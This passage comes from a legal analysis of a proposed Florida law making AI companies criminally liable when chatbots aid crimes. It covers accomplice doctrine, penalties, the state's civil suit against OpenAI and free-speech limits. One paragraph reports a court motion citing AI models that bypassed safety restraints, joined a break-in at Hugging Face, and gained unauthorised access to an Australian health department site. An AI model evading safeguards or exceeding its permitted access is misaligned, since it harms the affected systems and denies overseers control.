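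- Failing to prevent a crime is rarely aiding, unless the person had a separate duty to act.
- Routine business that occasionally happens to help a criminal is unlikely to count, even if the merchant knows that some customers will misuse the goods.

Kagan illustrated what counts as aiding with Direct Sales, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had actively promoted the doctor's crimes.

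The gunmakers had done nothing similar. They sold to independent wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the gunmakers monitored particular dealers. Mexico did not identify a single illegal sale that a particular gunmaker had aided. The rifles popular with cartels were also legal and popular with ordinary buyers. The companies' failure to make serial numbers that criminals could not remove also was not aiding, because it did not show that they had joined in anyone's crime.

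### What the two rulings mean for chatbots

Much of this reasoning would help an AI company. It offers the same chatbot to everyone, and knowing that a few of its users are criminals would not make it their accomplice. A complaint that it should have built better filters resembles Mexico's complaint about serial numbers.

But a chatbot company is much closer to the crime than the gunmakers were. It deals directly with the user and has a record of what he asked. Prosecutors could identify the crime, the time and the exact words that helped, which Mexico could not do. And a chatbot that composes an answer to a user's question does more than stand by. Uthmeier relied on this difference when he argued, in remarks quoted by The Capitolist, that AI "is not a silent tool" and that the company behind it "is not a bystander".

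He is right that the chatbot's answer is an active step, which was missing in *Taamneh*, but that doesn't prove the company intended the crime. A chatbot that answers everyone automatically is not singling out a criminal for special treatment, whereas Direct Sales had courted its customer and received warnings. Under the federal test, prosecutors would probably lose unless they had evidence about a particular person at the company.

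Florida does not have to use the federal test. *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* interprets a gun law together with the federal statute on accomplices. Neither ruling sets a constitutional minimum for aiding, so the Legislature could define the word more broadly, subject to separate constitutional limits on punishing speech. The rulings do not address whether the companies sued in those cases were negligent. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that Mexico had to allege aiding because the gun law does not let plaintiffs win by showing negligence alone.

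Supporters of the proposal could quote a concurring opinion by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought Mexico was asking courts to impose duties on the gun industry that legislatures had declined to impose. Uthmeier is taking the route she preferred by asking a legislature to impose duties on the AI industry. But if the bill used "aid or abet" without defining it, a company's lawyers would cite both rulings as the best account of the phrase's ordinary meaning, and a Florida judge might well agree.

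### Three provisions written for chatbots

New Hampshire has already made some chatbot output a crime through the New Hampshire General Court's *HB 143* (2025), which the governor signed on 1 August 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers providers of AI chat programs whose "sole purpose" is open-ended generated conversation. A provider endangers a child's welfare if it directs a message to the child knowing that the message "is made with the intent to facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit, or recommend" certain conduct, including sexually explicit conduct, illegal drug or alcohol use, self-harm, suicide and violent crime against another person. The child must be about to engage in that conduct "imminently".

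The mental state requirement makes this law very narrow, though its wording, particularly "facilitate", looks broad. The provider must know the intent behind a message when it directs the message to the child. With an automated chatbot, usually nobody at the company knows that the message exists, and it is unclear whose intent would count, since software has none in the legal sense. The law would apply to someone who deliberately set up a chatbot to urge children to hurt themselves, but probably not to a company whose general-purpose chatbot did so because of poor training. Such a company might also argue that conversation is not its product's sole purpose if the product writes code or makes images.

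A violation is a misdemeanour, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*. HB 143 also allows civil damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Before suing, the state attorney general must give the company 90 days to fix the problem and show that it has taken adequate steps to prevent a repeat. This is one way to reward safeguards, but it does not apply to prosecutions. Cloud providers are exempt when someone else supplies the content, and so are chatbots in video games or films.

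The federal GUARD Act would be easier to use against a company. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), in a substitute text by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, injure themselves, kill someone or carry out imminent violence. A parallel offence would cover chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000.

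Here the criminal act is offering the chatbot, so prosecutors would not need an employee who had read a particular conversation. They could use test results or many complaints from parents to show that the company knew of the chatbot's conduct, or ignored a serious risk of it, and kept the chatbot online. The bill is unclear on whether "solicits minors" describes a chatbot that did so once or only one that does so regularly. The phrase "per offense" is also unclear, because a company that keeps one chatbot online for a year might have committed one offense or thousands.

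The GUARD Act is still a bill. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June that federal action remained uncertain and states were acting without it.

As introduced for Tennessee's 2026 session, SB 1493 made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, among other things. Individuals convicted of a Class A felony in Tennessee face 15 to 60 years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to connect the training to any death, but they would have to show that the developer knew it was training the system to encourage suicide. A developer whose model encouraged suicide despite attempts to prevent it could reasonably deny knowing this.

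| Provision | Forbidden conduct | Mental state | Who it protects | Criminal penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Directing a message to a child to facilitate or encourage listed harms | Knowledge of the intent behind the message | Children under 18 | Misdemeanour | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act, 2026 substitute | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence, or that engages them in sexual conduct | Knowledge or recklessness | Children under 18 | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence | Bill in Congress |
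| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI to encourage suicide, among other things | Knowledge | Anyone | Class A felony | Introduced for the 2026 session |

All three provisions mainly concern chatbots that urge people to do harm. So does a Texas law that the ABA Journal describes as prohibiting the use of AI to encourage self-harm or violence. None of them would clearly cover ChatGPT's published answers to Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. He was 20, so the two provisions on children would not apply, and the answers gave him information without urging him to attack anyone. A Florida law that covered both information and encouragement, for users of any age, would go considerably further than any of them.

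### One question under five definitions

Suppose Florida made a company guilty whenever its chatbot's answer helps someone commit a crime and the company had the required mental state. A man in Orlando asks a chatbot what time his neighbourhood market closes on Saturday, and it gives him the time, which is also on the market's website. On Saturday he waits until closing time, when the flower seller's cash box is full, and robs her. Nobody at the company read the conversation.

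Under strict liability, the company is guilty simply because the chatbot's answer helped the robber choose a time. It is not guilty under the other four definitions. It was not negligent, because a reasonably careful company would let its chatbot give out a market's opening hours. It was not reckless, because it did not ignore a serious and unjustified risk. It also did not know about the robbery or want it to happen.

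Now suppose the man had told the chatbot, ten minutes before asking about the market, that he was going to rob the flower seller. The result under strict liability would be the same, but the result under negligence might change. Prosecutors could argue that a careful company would have built a chatbot that detected the threat and stopped helping him. The jury would have to decide how reliably a careful company's chatbot would do that.

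To prove recklessness, prosecutors would need evidence of the threat and evidence that the company knew its chatbot tended to overlook threats like it. A test report showing that the chatbot forgot such threats after a few messages would be enough if managers had read the report and released the chatbot anyway. The company would still not be guilty under the knowledge and intent definitions, because no person at the company knew about the threat.

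The result under a knowledge standard would change if an employee read the threat before the man asked his question and deliberately left the chatbot available to him, provided the law treats her knowledge as the company's. Intent would still be hard to prove, because she may have thought he was joking or been too busy to act, without wanting him to rob anyone. A Florida jury can sometimes infer intent when a person knowingly helps a criminal, but leaving his account open is weaker evidence of intent than handing him a weapon.

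| Definition | Question alone | Threat that nobody read | Threat that an employee read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Guilty if a careful company's chatbot would have reacted | Probably guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Guilty only if the company knew its chatbot overlooked threats | Probably guilty if she took the threat seriously |
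| Knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if she understood that he meant it |
| Intent | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

The table is based on a law that requires only a loose link between the answer and the crime. If the law required proof that the robbery would not have happened without the chatbot, the company would probably be found not guilty in every case in the table, because the man could have looked at the market's website. A legislature that wanted the threat of prosecution to matter would have to reject that test, as Florida already does for human helpers. It could instead require that the answer gave the criminal real help, even if he could have found the information elsewhere.

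Real threats are also often less clear than this one. The man might have written that at those prices someone ought to rob the flower seller, which is probably a joke. He might have made a serious threat six months earlier, or from another account. The drafter would have to decide how clear and how recent a threat must be before the company has to react.

### The dispute over a broad definition

Uthmeier argues for a broad definition on the grounds that companies design and control their chatbots and make a great deal of money from them, which he told reporters in Tampa, according to FOX 13. Control is the stronger reason. The flower seller could not have made the chatbot safer, and the police did not know about the conversation. Only the company could see how its chatbot responded to threats across all its users and change those responses. A law that required intent would give the company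 little reason to do either, since prosecutors could almost never prove that somebody wanted the crime when the answers were automated.

Companies can also detect some dangerous conversations already. Rinkerman quotes OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of Trusted Contact, a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative. The company may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. But these users have chosen to take part, and someone who writes about hurting himself is easier to identify than a robber who asks about opening hours.

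The main argument for a narrow definition is that ordinary answers look criminal in hindsight. After a market is robbed, a prosecutor reads the robber's question about closing time as part of a plan, even though countless shoppers ask the same thing. Suppose that one in a million people who ask when a market closes is planning to rob it. A filter that caught 99% of robbers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 shoppers for every robber it caught.

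A company that feared prosecution could refuse them all. The same caution would affect a novelist asking how burglars work, or a woman asking which streets are empty at night because she wants to avoid them. The company could also monitor users more closely to tell them apart, the surveillance problem Eugene Volokh raised about the OpenAI investigation. Perry reported that OpenAI said in April it would prioritise safety while "balancing privacy and other civil liberties". One of the unanswered questions FOX 35 Orlando listed about the proposal was how companies would separate lawful from unlawful use while protecting privacy and free speech.

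Ambrose (2026) makes a related case for narrow rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose recommends safeguards aimed at documented harms instead of content restrictions and blanket bans, and warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. The paper is about children's safety, not accomplices to crime, but a company would have similar trouble if every state defined aiding differently, and might apply the strictest definition everywhere.

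The argument from hindsight is very strong against strict liability, which would punish the company for answering the question about the market even if the man had never made a threat. It is much weaker against a law based on recklessness. If a company's own tests show that its chatbot keeps helping people who have just announced a robbery, the company can see the danger in advance. The argument from control is a good reason to reject an intent requirement, but it does not justify punishing a company that could not have known anything was wrong.

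Both sides might therefore accept a law that applied only when a user had clearly stated a criminal plan and the company had recklessly released a chatbot that would help him anyway. But such a law would probably not cover the case Uthmeier cites most, because Ikner stated no plan in the published messages. Covering it would mean punishing companies for failing to infer a plan from a series of questions, which would require much closer monitoring of everyone else who asks them.

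## The proposed penalties compared with those Florida already has

A company cannot go to prison, so the effect of a conviction under Uthmeier's proposal would depend entirely on the penalties that came with it. The four he announced were fines, restitution, monitorship and suspension. Florida judges can already order some version of each, and the state is seeking several similar remedies against OpenAI in a civil suit that does not require proof of a crime.

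### Fines

Section 775.083 of the Florida Statutes, set out in the Florida Senate's *Fines* (2024), caps the fine for each conviction. The amounts are very small for a large AI company. Orlando Weekly reported that ChatGPT was bringing in $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. That is about $126 a second. The last column of the table shows how long ChatGPT took to earn each fine at that rate.

| Conviction | Fixed maximum fine | ChatGPT's earning time, late 2024 |
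|---|---|---|
| Second-degree misdemeanour | $500 | 4 seconds |
| First-degree misdemeanour | $1,000 | 8 seconds |
| Third-degree felony | $5,000 | 40 seconds |
| First- or second-degree felony | $10,000 | 80 seconds |
| Life felony | $15,000 | 2 minutes |
| Capital felony | None | Not applicable |

The last row applies to first-degree murder, a capital felony and the charge Uthmeier says a person in ChatGPT's place would face. Section 775.083 allows fines only for "an offense other than a capital felony". A human murderer faces death or life in prison, so legislators had little reason to add a fine. But if a jury convicted OpenAI as a principal in the Florida State University murders, the judge could not fine it under this section, and the company would owe $50 in court costs. Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 775.0835* (2025) describes a separate provision that lets judges add a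 fine of up to $10,000 for any felony that injured or killed someone. A company convicted of manslaughter, a less serious crime, could be fined far more.

A company could pay more than the fixed amounts because, for every offence it covers, section 775.083 also lets the judge impose a fine of double the offender's gain or double the victim's loss. The maximum depends heavily on what the company's offence was. Suppose the Tampa burglar paid $20 a month for his chatbot for a year and stole jewellery worth $30,000. If the company's crime was giving him the answer, it gained at most $240, and the largest fine would be $60,000, double the victim's loss. If the crime was releasing an unsafe chatbot, prosecutors could argue that the company gained everything it earned from that version in Florida. If it earned $40 million, the fine could reach $80 million.

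The company would reply that nearly all of that money came from harmless conversations, and that "gain" means profit, not revenue. It could also insist that a jury decide the figure. The US Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, in a case about a gas company convicted of storing mercury without a permit. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt.

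Section 775.083 also allows higher fines where another statute authorizes them, and several Florida statutes do. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 775.0844* allows a fine of $500,000 or double the gain or loss, whichever is greater, for aggravated white-collar crime, a category that includes some frauds on 20 or more people. ChatGPT would have earned $500,000 in a little over an hour. The racketeering law allows a fine of three times the "gross value gained" or the gross loss caused, according to Justia's *Criminal penalties and alternative fine* (2007). The word "gross" would weaken the argument that only profit counts.

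To impose the "hefty" fines Uthmeier promised, the bill therefore needs to specify an amount or a formula. If it only classified the new crime as a second-degree felony, the fixed maximum would be $10,000. A fine set as a multiple of the chatbot's gross Florida revenue would be much harder for a large company to ignore, without ruining a small company that had earned little.

### Payments to victims

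Section 775.089 already requires Florida judges to order restitution for any damage or loss that an offence caused "directly or indirectly", unless they find clear and compelling reasons not to. Restitution can cover medical care, therapy, lost income and, if the victim died, funeral costs. The prosecutor only has to show that the amount is more likely than not correct. Unlike a fine, which goes into a public fund, restitution goes to the victims or their families.

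The difficulty for Uthmeier's proposal is causation, because Florida courts order restitution only if the offence caused the loss and bears a significant relationship to it. In *Schuette v. State* (2002), the Florida Supreme Court held that a driver whose crime was driving with a suspended licence did not have to pay restitution for damage from a crash, because her lack of a valid licence had not caused the crash.

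A company convicted under a strict liability law over the Orlando market robbery could use the same argument, because the robber could have found the closing time on the market's website. The flower seller, whom the law was meant to help, might then get nothing from the company despite the conviction.

This problem is smaller under Florida's existing law on principals, because someone who helps with a robbery is guilty of the robbery itself, which caused the loss. If the company were instead guilty of a new, separate crime of letting a chatbot participate, its offence would not be the robbery. The bill could address this with a sentence treating the victims of the user's crime as victims of the company's crime. It would also have to say whether the company owes the whole loss or only a share. A robber seldom has much money, so in practice a company liable for the whole loss would pay nearly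 all of it.

Restitution does not compensate for pain or grief, which can be most of what a bereaved family seeks, but families can sue for that themselves. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal suit by a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. A conviction could help plaintiffs like her more than restitution would, because under section 775.089 a convicted defendant cannot deny the essential facts of the offence in the victim's later civil suit. The plaintiff would still have to prove the size of her loss, and the court would subtract any restitution she had received.

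### Monitorship

A corporate monitor is usually a lawyer or consultant with a team. Monitors read internal documents, interview staff, test the company's controls and report to the court or the prosecutors. They recommend changes but do not run the business. The company pays for the monitor's work.

At an AI company, a monitor might check whether staff tested a model before release, whether the model kept failing the same tests, and how quickly reviewers looked at conversations flagged for violence. Few people outside the leading AI companies could judge such tests well, and many of those people have worked for one of the companies or might want to. The monitor would also see trade secrets and perhaps users' private conversations, so the court would need confidentiality rules.

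Florida has no general statute on corporate monitors, but a judge could probably appoint one as a condition of probation. The standard conditions in the state's probation law, chapter 948, are written for human offenders and include reporting to a probation officer, allowing home visits and working at a suitable job, but judges can add others. Under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Biller v. State* (1993), such an added condition is invalid if it has no connection to the crime, concerns conduct that is not itself criminal, and has no reasonable relationship to preventing future crimes. A monitor for safety testing would easily meet this standard if the crime were releasing a dangerous chatbot.

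Probation would be harder to enforce against a company. When a person breaks probation, the judge can impose any sentence that was available at the start, usually prison. A company would face only the fine it had avoided the first time, perhaps $10,000. Florida also doesn't allow probation for offences punishable by death, so a company convicted of first-degree murder could escape a monitor as well as the ordinary fine. Uthmeier's bill would add meaningfully to existing law if it gave judges an express power to appoint monitors and set a daily penalty for obstructing them.

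Federal courts have much more experience with this. Federal judges can put organisations on probation, and the federal sentencing guidelines recommend it when a company with at least 50 employees lacks an effective programme for preventing crime. The judge can order the company to create such a programme, submit regular reports and let court-appointed experts examine its records.

Court supervision can expose a company's problems and still change too little, as it did with the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of pipeline safety violations and obstruction after a gas explosion in San Bruno killed eight people. The judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, and imposed five years of probation with a monitor. The supervising judge later used the probation to demand answers about tree-trimming and power lines, which were unrelated to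 gas. But the company's equipment kept starting wildfires, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the worst of these fires. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge wrote that the company was still a menace to California.

Federal prosecutors more often get monitors by agreement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but promise to drop it if the company admits the facts, reforms and keeps to the agreement for a set period. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that poor controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years, and prosecutors then dropped the charges. The case resembles Uthmeier's complaint about chatbots because the bank had provided an ordinary service to criminals it should have detected. In May 2025 the Justice Department limited its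 use of monitors, telling prosecutors in its Criminal Division to require them only where the benefits justified the cost and to cap their fees.

Because Florida prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, they could offer AI companies similar agreements without a new statute on monitors, but they lack a charge that a company has reason to fear.

### Suspension under the racketeering law

Florida law already allows harsher measures than suspension, the penalty Uthmeier was most hesitant about. Under section 895.05, part of the state's racketeering law, a circuit judge can order a defendant to give up its interest in a business, restrict its future activities, or bar it from the same kind of work. The judge can also dissolve a business, suspend its state licences, or revoke the certificate that allows an out-of-state corporation to do business in Florida. These are civil orders, so the state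 can seek them without first winning a criminal conviction.

A racketeering order against a chatbot company would be difficult to get because the state must show a pattern of at least two related incidents of crimes on a long list, which includes homicide and many kinds of fraud. Two killings by people who had asked the same chatbot for advice would not be enough. The state would have to show that the company itself had committed or aided the crimes, so it would again need to find somebody there with the necessary intent. To revoke an out-of-state company's certificate, the judge must also find that its board or a managerial agent authorised or engaged in the racketeering, and that the public interest requires revocation to prevent further crime.

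A suspension power in Uthmeier's bill would avoid most of these requirements. Prosecutors would need only one conviction, and they would not have to prove a pattern of crimes or, perhaps, a manager's guilt. The racketeering law is still a useful model for the drafter, because it requires judges to make "due provision for the rights of innocent persons" before issuing an order. In a chatbot case, those people would include almost all of the chatbot's users.

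Florida's other existing power is over companies incorporated elsewhere, which it calls foreign corporations. The Department of State can revoke the certificate of authority they normally need from the state. The grounds are mostly clerical, such as failing to file an annual report or to keep an agent in Florida who can receive legal papers. All five OpenAI companies in the state's civil suit are Delaware entities based in San Francisco, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

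Revoking a certificate would not necessarily take ChatGPT offline in Florida. The corporation statute does not require a certificate for purely interstate business, and a Californian company could argue that this exemption covers serving a website to Floridians. A company without a required certificate mainly loses the right to sue in Florida courts until it gets one and owes modest civil penalties, but its contracts remain valid. Suspension would therefore require a court order directing the company to stop offering the chatbot to people in Florida, with contempt fines for disobeying it.

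### What suspending a chatbot would involve

The company would have to work out which users are in Florida. It could block internet addresses that appear to be in the state, refuse payment cards with Florida billing addresses, and ask app stores to hide the app from Florida accounts. Each method would misidentify some users. An internet address can make someone in southern Georgia appear to be in Florida, and a billing address doesn't show that a tourist from Ohio is in the state. A user can also get around the internet address block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a computer somewhere else.

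Italy tried something close to this in 2023. Its data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose. This quick adaptation suggests that a short suspension would do less damage to Florida than one might expect, but also that it would protect Floridians less, since a user planning a crime has at least as much reason as a programmer to install a VPN.

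Italians could also still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Similarly, a Florida order barring OpenAI from doing business in the state might not stop Microsoft from selling access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. An order against the models themselves would stop those sales, but it would punish companies that had not been convicted of anything.

A suspension would most seriously affect businesses that have built a chatbot into their own products. If a court suspended the developer whose model the Tampa home-repair app uses, the app could stop answering that day. Its owner could switch to another developer's model, but would have to rewrite the instructions and test the answers again. A clinic that used the model to draft patient letters might need weeks to approve a replacement. The home-repair business might not have the lawyers and backup suppliers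 that the developer's large customers would have.

A careful order could give business customers 60 or 90 days to move, let users download their saved conversations, and let people who had paid in advance get refunds. It could also suspend only part of the service, such as new accounts or the model that had failed. Such an order would cost the company less but be much easier for a judge to justify. A suspension would not affect a model whose weights people in Florida had already downloaded.

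Blocking has one clear advantage over probation and the fixed fine for a felony, because its cost grows with the company's business in the state. A company that earns $100 million a year in Florida would lose roughly $8 million in a month of blocking, and more if some customers never returned.

### The civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Uthmeier's office is already pursuing OpenAI for money and court orders without charging a crime. On 1 June 2026 it sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive, in Highlands County, a rural county in central Florida. The complaint has ten counts:

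- four under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law, for unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception, and collecting data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy rules;
- negligence and gross negligence;
- two of strict liability for a defective product, one for ChatGPT's design and one for failing to warn users;
- fraudulent misrepresentation about its safety for teenagers, the only count that leaves out Altman; and
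- public nuisance.

The state wants damages, including punitive damages, and permanent orders against the practices it complains of. It also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection law. A company acts wilfully under that law even if it did not realise it was treating consumers unfairly or deceiving them, as long as it ought to have realised, so carelessness is enough. The maximum civil penalty for one violation equals the fixed criminal fine for a second-degree felony, but the state faces a lower burden of proof.

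The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, tens of thousands of them under 13. If a court found 20,000 users under 13 and counted one violation for each, the maximum would be $200 million. That is about 18 days of ChatGPT's revenue at the late 2024 rate, and a small amount for a company worth more than $850 billion, according to the complaint. A judge could also set the penalty far below the maximum.

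Some of the evidence in the complaint would matter in a criminal case too. The complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". It also alleges that OpenAI gave a later model, GPT-4o, one week of safety evaluation instead of months so that it could launch a day before a rival Google product, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this could support a charge based on recklessness, but not one that required intent. The complaint says that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of its ten counts requires the state to prove criminal aiding and abetting.

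The parties spent the suit's first summer disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, and in July the state asked for it to be sent back (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The children's privacy count relies on a federal law, which gave OpenAI an argument for federal jurisdiction. The state had tried to prevent this by stating in its complaint that it brought no federal claims. In September the judge returned the case to state court, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims merely because they were based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

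On 28 September the state asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the suit continued. The injunction would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The first restriction resembles monitorship and the second a partial suspension, two of the four criminal penalties Uthmeier proposes, but this case involves no criminal charge.

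Much of the motion concerns a different danger from the one in the original suit. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites OpenAI models that bypassed safety restraints, including in the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also refers to reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, most not known to have caused real-world harm. "Stop calling it safe," Uthmeier said in a video. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

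A Florida judge considering a temporary injunction usually asks whether the party seeking it is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, whether money could repair that harm, and what the public interest requires. The request about minors fits the suit, since several counts concern children in Florida. The request about new models is harder to defend. The incidents are alarming, but hacking an Australian website is not closely related to deceiving Florida consumers, and a county court would be controlling research done mostly in California. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models before the state filed, although it resumed on 1 October.

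Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, listed the motion as still under deliberation in mid-November, and no ruling had been reported by early December. If the court grants even the narrower request, lawmakers will reasonably ask why the attorney general needs a criminal law to get the same result.

### The civil fines in SB 482

The Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), which died in the House that year, would have raised civil penalties without creating a crime. The attorney general's department could have collected up to $50,000 per violation, five times the maximum in the OpenAI suit. A company with a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless violations of the rules on children's accounts could also have faced punitive damages. A child whose account was involved could have recovered up to $10,000.

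The bill penalized violations of its rules on children's use of companion chatbots only if they were knowing or reckless. It set no such requirement for the rule that a chatbot must remind users at least hourly that they are not talking to a human. If a software bug kept that reminder from appearing once for each of 1,000 Floridians, and a court counted each failure separately, the company could have owed $50 million.

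The bill softened this by allowing the department to give a company 45 days to fix a violation. If the company fixed it to the department's satisfaction, the state could not sue over it. The department could not offer this to a company that had wilfully ignored a child's age. The bill also stated that operators offering a chatbot to people in Florida were doing business there and subject to the state's courts. That would remove a Californian company's likely argument that Florida courts have no jurisdiction over it. Uthmeier's bill could include the same clause.

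A repair period makes sense for a missing reminder, but much less sense after a chatbot has helped someone commit murder. On this point, Uthmeier has a good argument that SB 482 would not have been enough. But legislators could write a civil penalty with no repair period, or set it at a percentage of revenue.

### What a conviction would add

The main thing a conviction adds to a civil judgment is a public finding that the company committed a crime. Customers, investors and recruits might react more strongly to that than to another large settlement, and federal agencies can exclude convicted companies from government contracts. The usual example of how severe the consequences can be is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice over shredded Enron documents. It stopped auditing public companies within months, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction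 in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Andersen was unusual, though, because its business depended on public trust in its signature and on permission to audit. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for public companies that failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. An AI company needs no licence to offer a chatbot in Florida, and its users may care more about how well the product works than about a conviction. The stigma would probably hurt most with schools, hospitals and government buyers, who have to justify their choice of supplier.

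However, prosecutors would have to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury, while in the civil suit the state generally has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. How much that difference matters depends on what mental state, if any, the bill requires. Under strict liability, prosecutors could prove most of the case with the chat log alone, so the higher burden would make little difference. Under recklessness, the trial would depend on what managers knew and how seriously they took it. Internal emails usually leave some room for an innocent explanation, which can be enough for an acquittal but might not be enough to win a civil case.

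The severity of the penalties could also make prosecutors less willing to use them. A congressional staff report on the HSBC case found that Justice Department leaders decided against prosecution partly because they feared a conviction would harm the financial system. A Florida prosecutor might similarly hesitate to seek the suspension of a chatbot that the state's hospitals and universities relied on, and the company could use that reluctance in negotiations.

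Civil law is therefore usually the better way for Florida to obtain money or restrict a product. A civil case is quicker to start and requires less proof, and civil law already applies to Altman personally, unlike the announced penalties. A criminal law would be most useful against a company that had paid civil penalties, promised to fix its chatbot and then knowingly released another with the same fault. By then a civil fine would look like an ordinary business expense, and the company's earlier promises would give prosecutors evidence that it knew about the fault, which they lack today.

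## Free speech, platform immunity and federal limits on the proposal

A chatbot can help a burglar only by giving him words or images, so a company charged under Uthmeier's law would almost certainly invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. It could also argue that the law was too vague or that federal law overrode it. How well these defences worked would depend mostly on details still unsettled in the bill, above all the mental state prosecutors would have to prove.

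### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Orlando came close to deciding whether the First Amendment covers chatbots, but the case settled first. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her allegations are set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge's order in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She alleged that Sewell became dependent on Character.AI, mainly its *Game of Thrones* characters, in the ten months before his death. In his last conversation, she alleged, he asked one of them what she would say if he could come home to her right now, and it urged him to.

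The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference".

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let an Oklahoma beer seller defend the rights of young men barred from buying its beer. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company's lawyers had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained which features of those media justify the protection or whether chatbots share them.

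Conway therefore left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, a question she could have decided later with evidence about how the system worked. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. The settlement also covered Google and the company's founders, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Conway then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed her earlier order, and it does not bind other judges.

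Conway also held that Garcia could treat the app as a defective product so far as her claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A bill that punished companies for releasing a chatbot without adequate safeguards could rely on the same distinction. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism is stronger for content filters than for age checks, because a court can assess an age check without reading any conversations but cannot decide whether a filter should have stopped advice about patio doors without judging the advice.

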